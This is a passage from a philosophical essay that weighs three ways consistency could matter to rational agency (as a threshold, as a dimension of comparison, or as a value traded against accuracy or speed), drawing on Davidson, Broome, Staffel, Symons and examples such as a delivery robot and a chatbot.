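Consistency could matter to rational agency in three ways. The first is as a *threshold*, which would be the minimum a system must reach to be an agent at all. Davidson and Cherniak both defend such a minimum, and the case of the parcel that goes back and forth gives a practical reason to accept one. But this minimum is low, and Victor and Lind both pass it easily. The argument against incoherent systems works only if the threshold is so high that a single unrepaired contradiction puts a system below it. Even Broome, who holds that rationality consists in coherence, concludes only that someone with contradictory beliefs is not *fully* rational.

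If consistency is a *dimension*, it is one of several respects in which agents differ, as Shea suggests for coherence among goals. Victor would rank above Lind on consistency but far below her on accuracy, and there might be no overall ranking that everyone had to accept. A system without self-revision could rank low on consistency and still be an agent. Pethick (2025), in *Illusions of Degree*, challenges the common assumption that coherence comes in degrees. Even if Pethick is right, a set of attitudes can be closer to or further from full coherence, as Staffel's measure shows for credences, and that is enough to compare agents.

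If consistency is a *value to trade*, an agent or its designer may give up some of it for accuracy, speed or safety, as the car buyer and the delivery robot do. This position is about what an agent should aim for, whereas the previous one was about how we should describe an agent. Two people could agree on exactly how inconsistent a chatbot is and still disagree about whether its developers should use more computing power to make it consistent.

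The three positions are compatible if the threshold is low. Trading consistency for other things may itself require a threshold. Symons points out that a person who decides to leave some inconsistencies alone has to compare the value of consistency with the value of other things, and that this comparison must be reasonably consistent. If Lind decided that checking old notes was not worth her time, and in the same train of thought that nothing mattered more than checking them, she would not have made a trade. This limits how much consistency an agent can give up by its own decision, but not how much natural selection might trade away in an animal or engineers might trade away in a robot.
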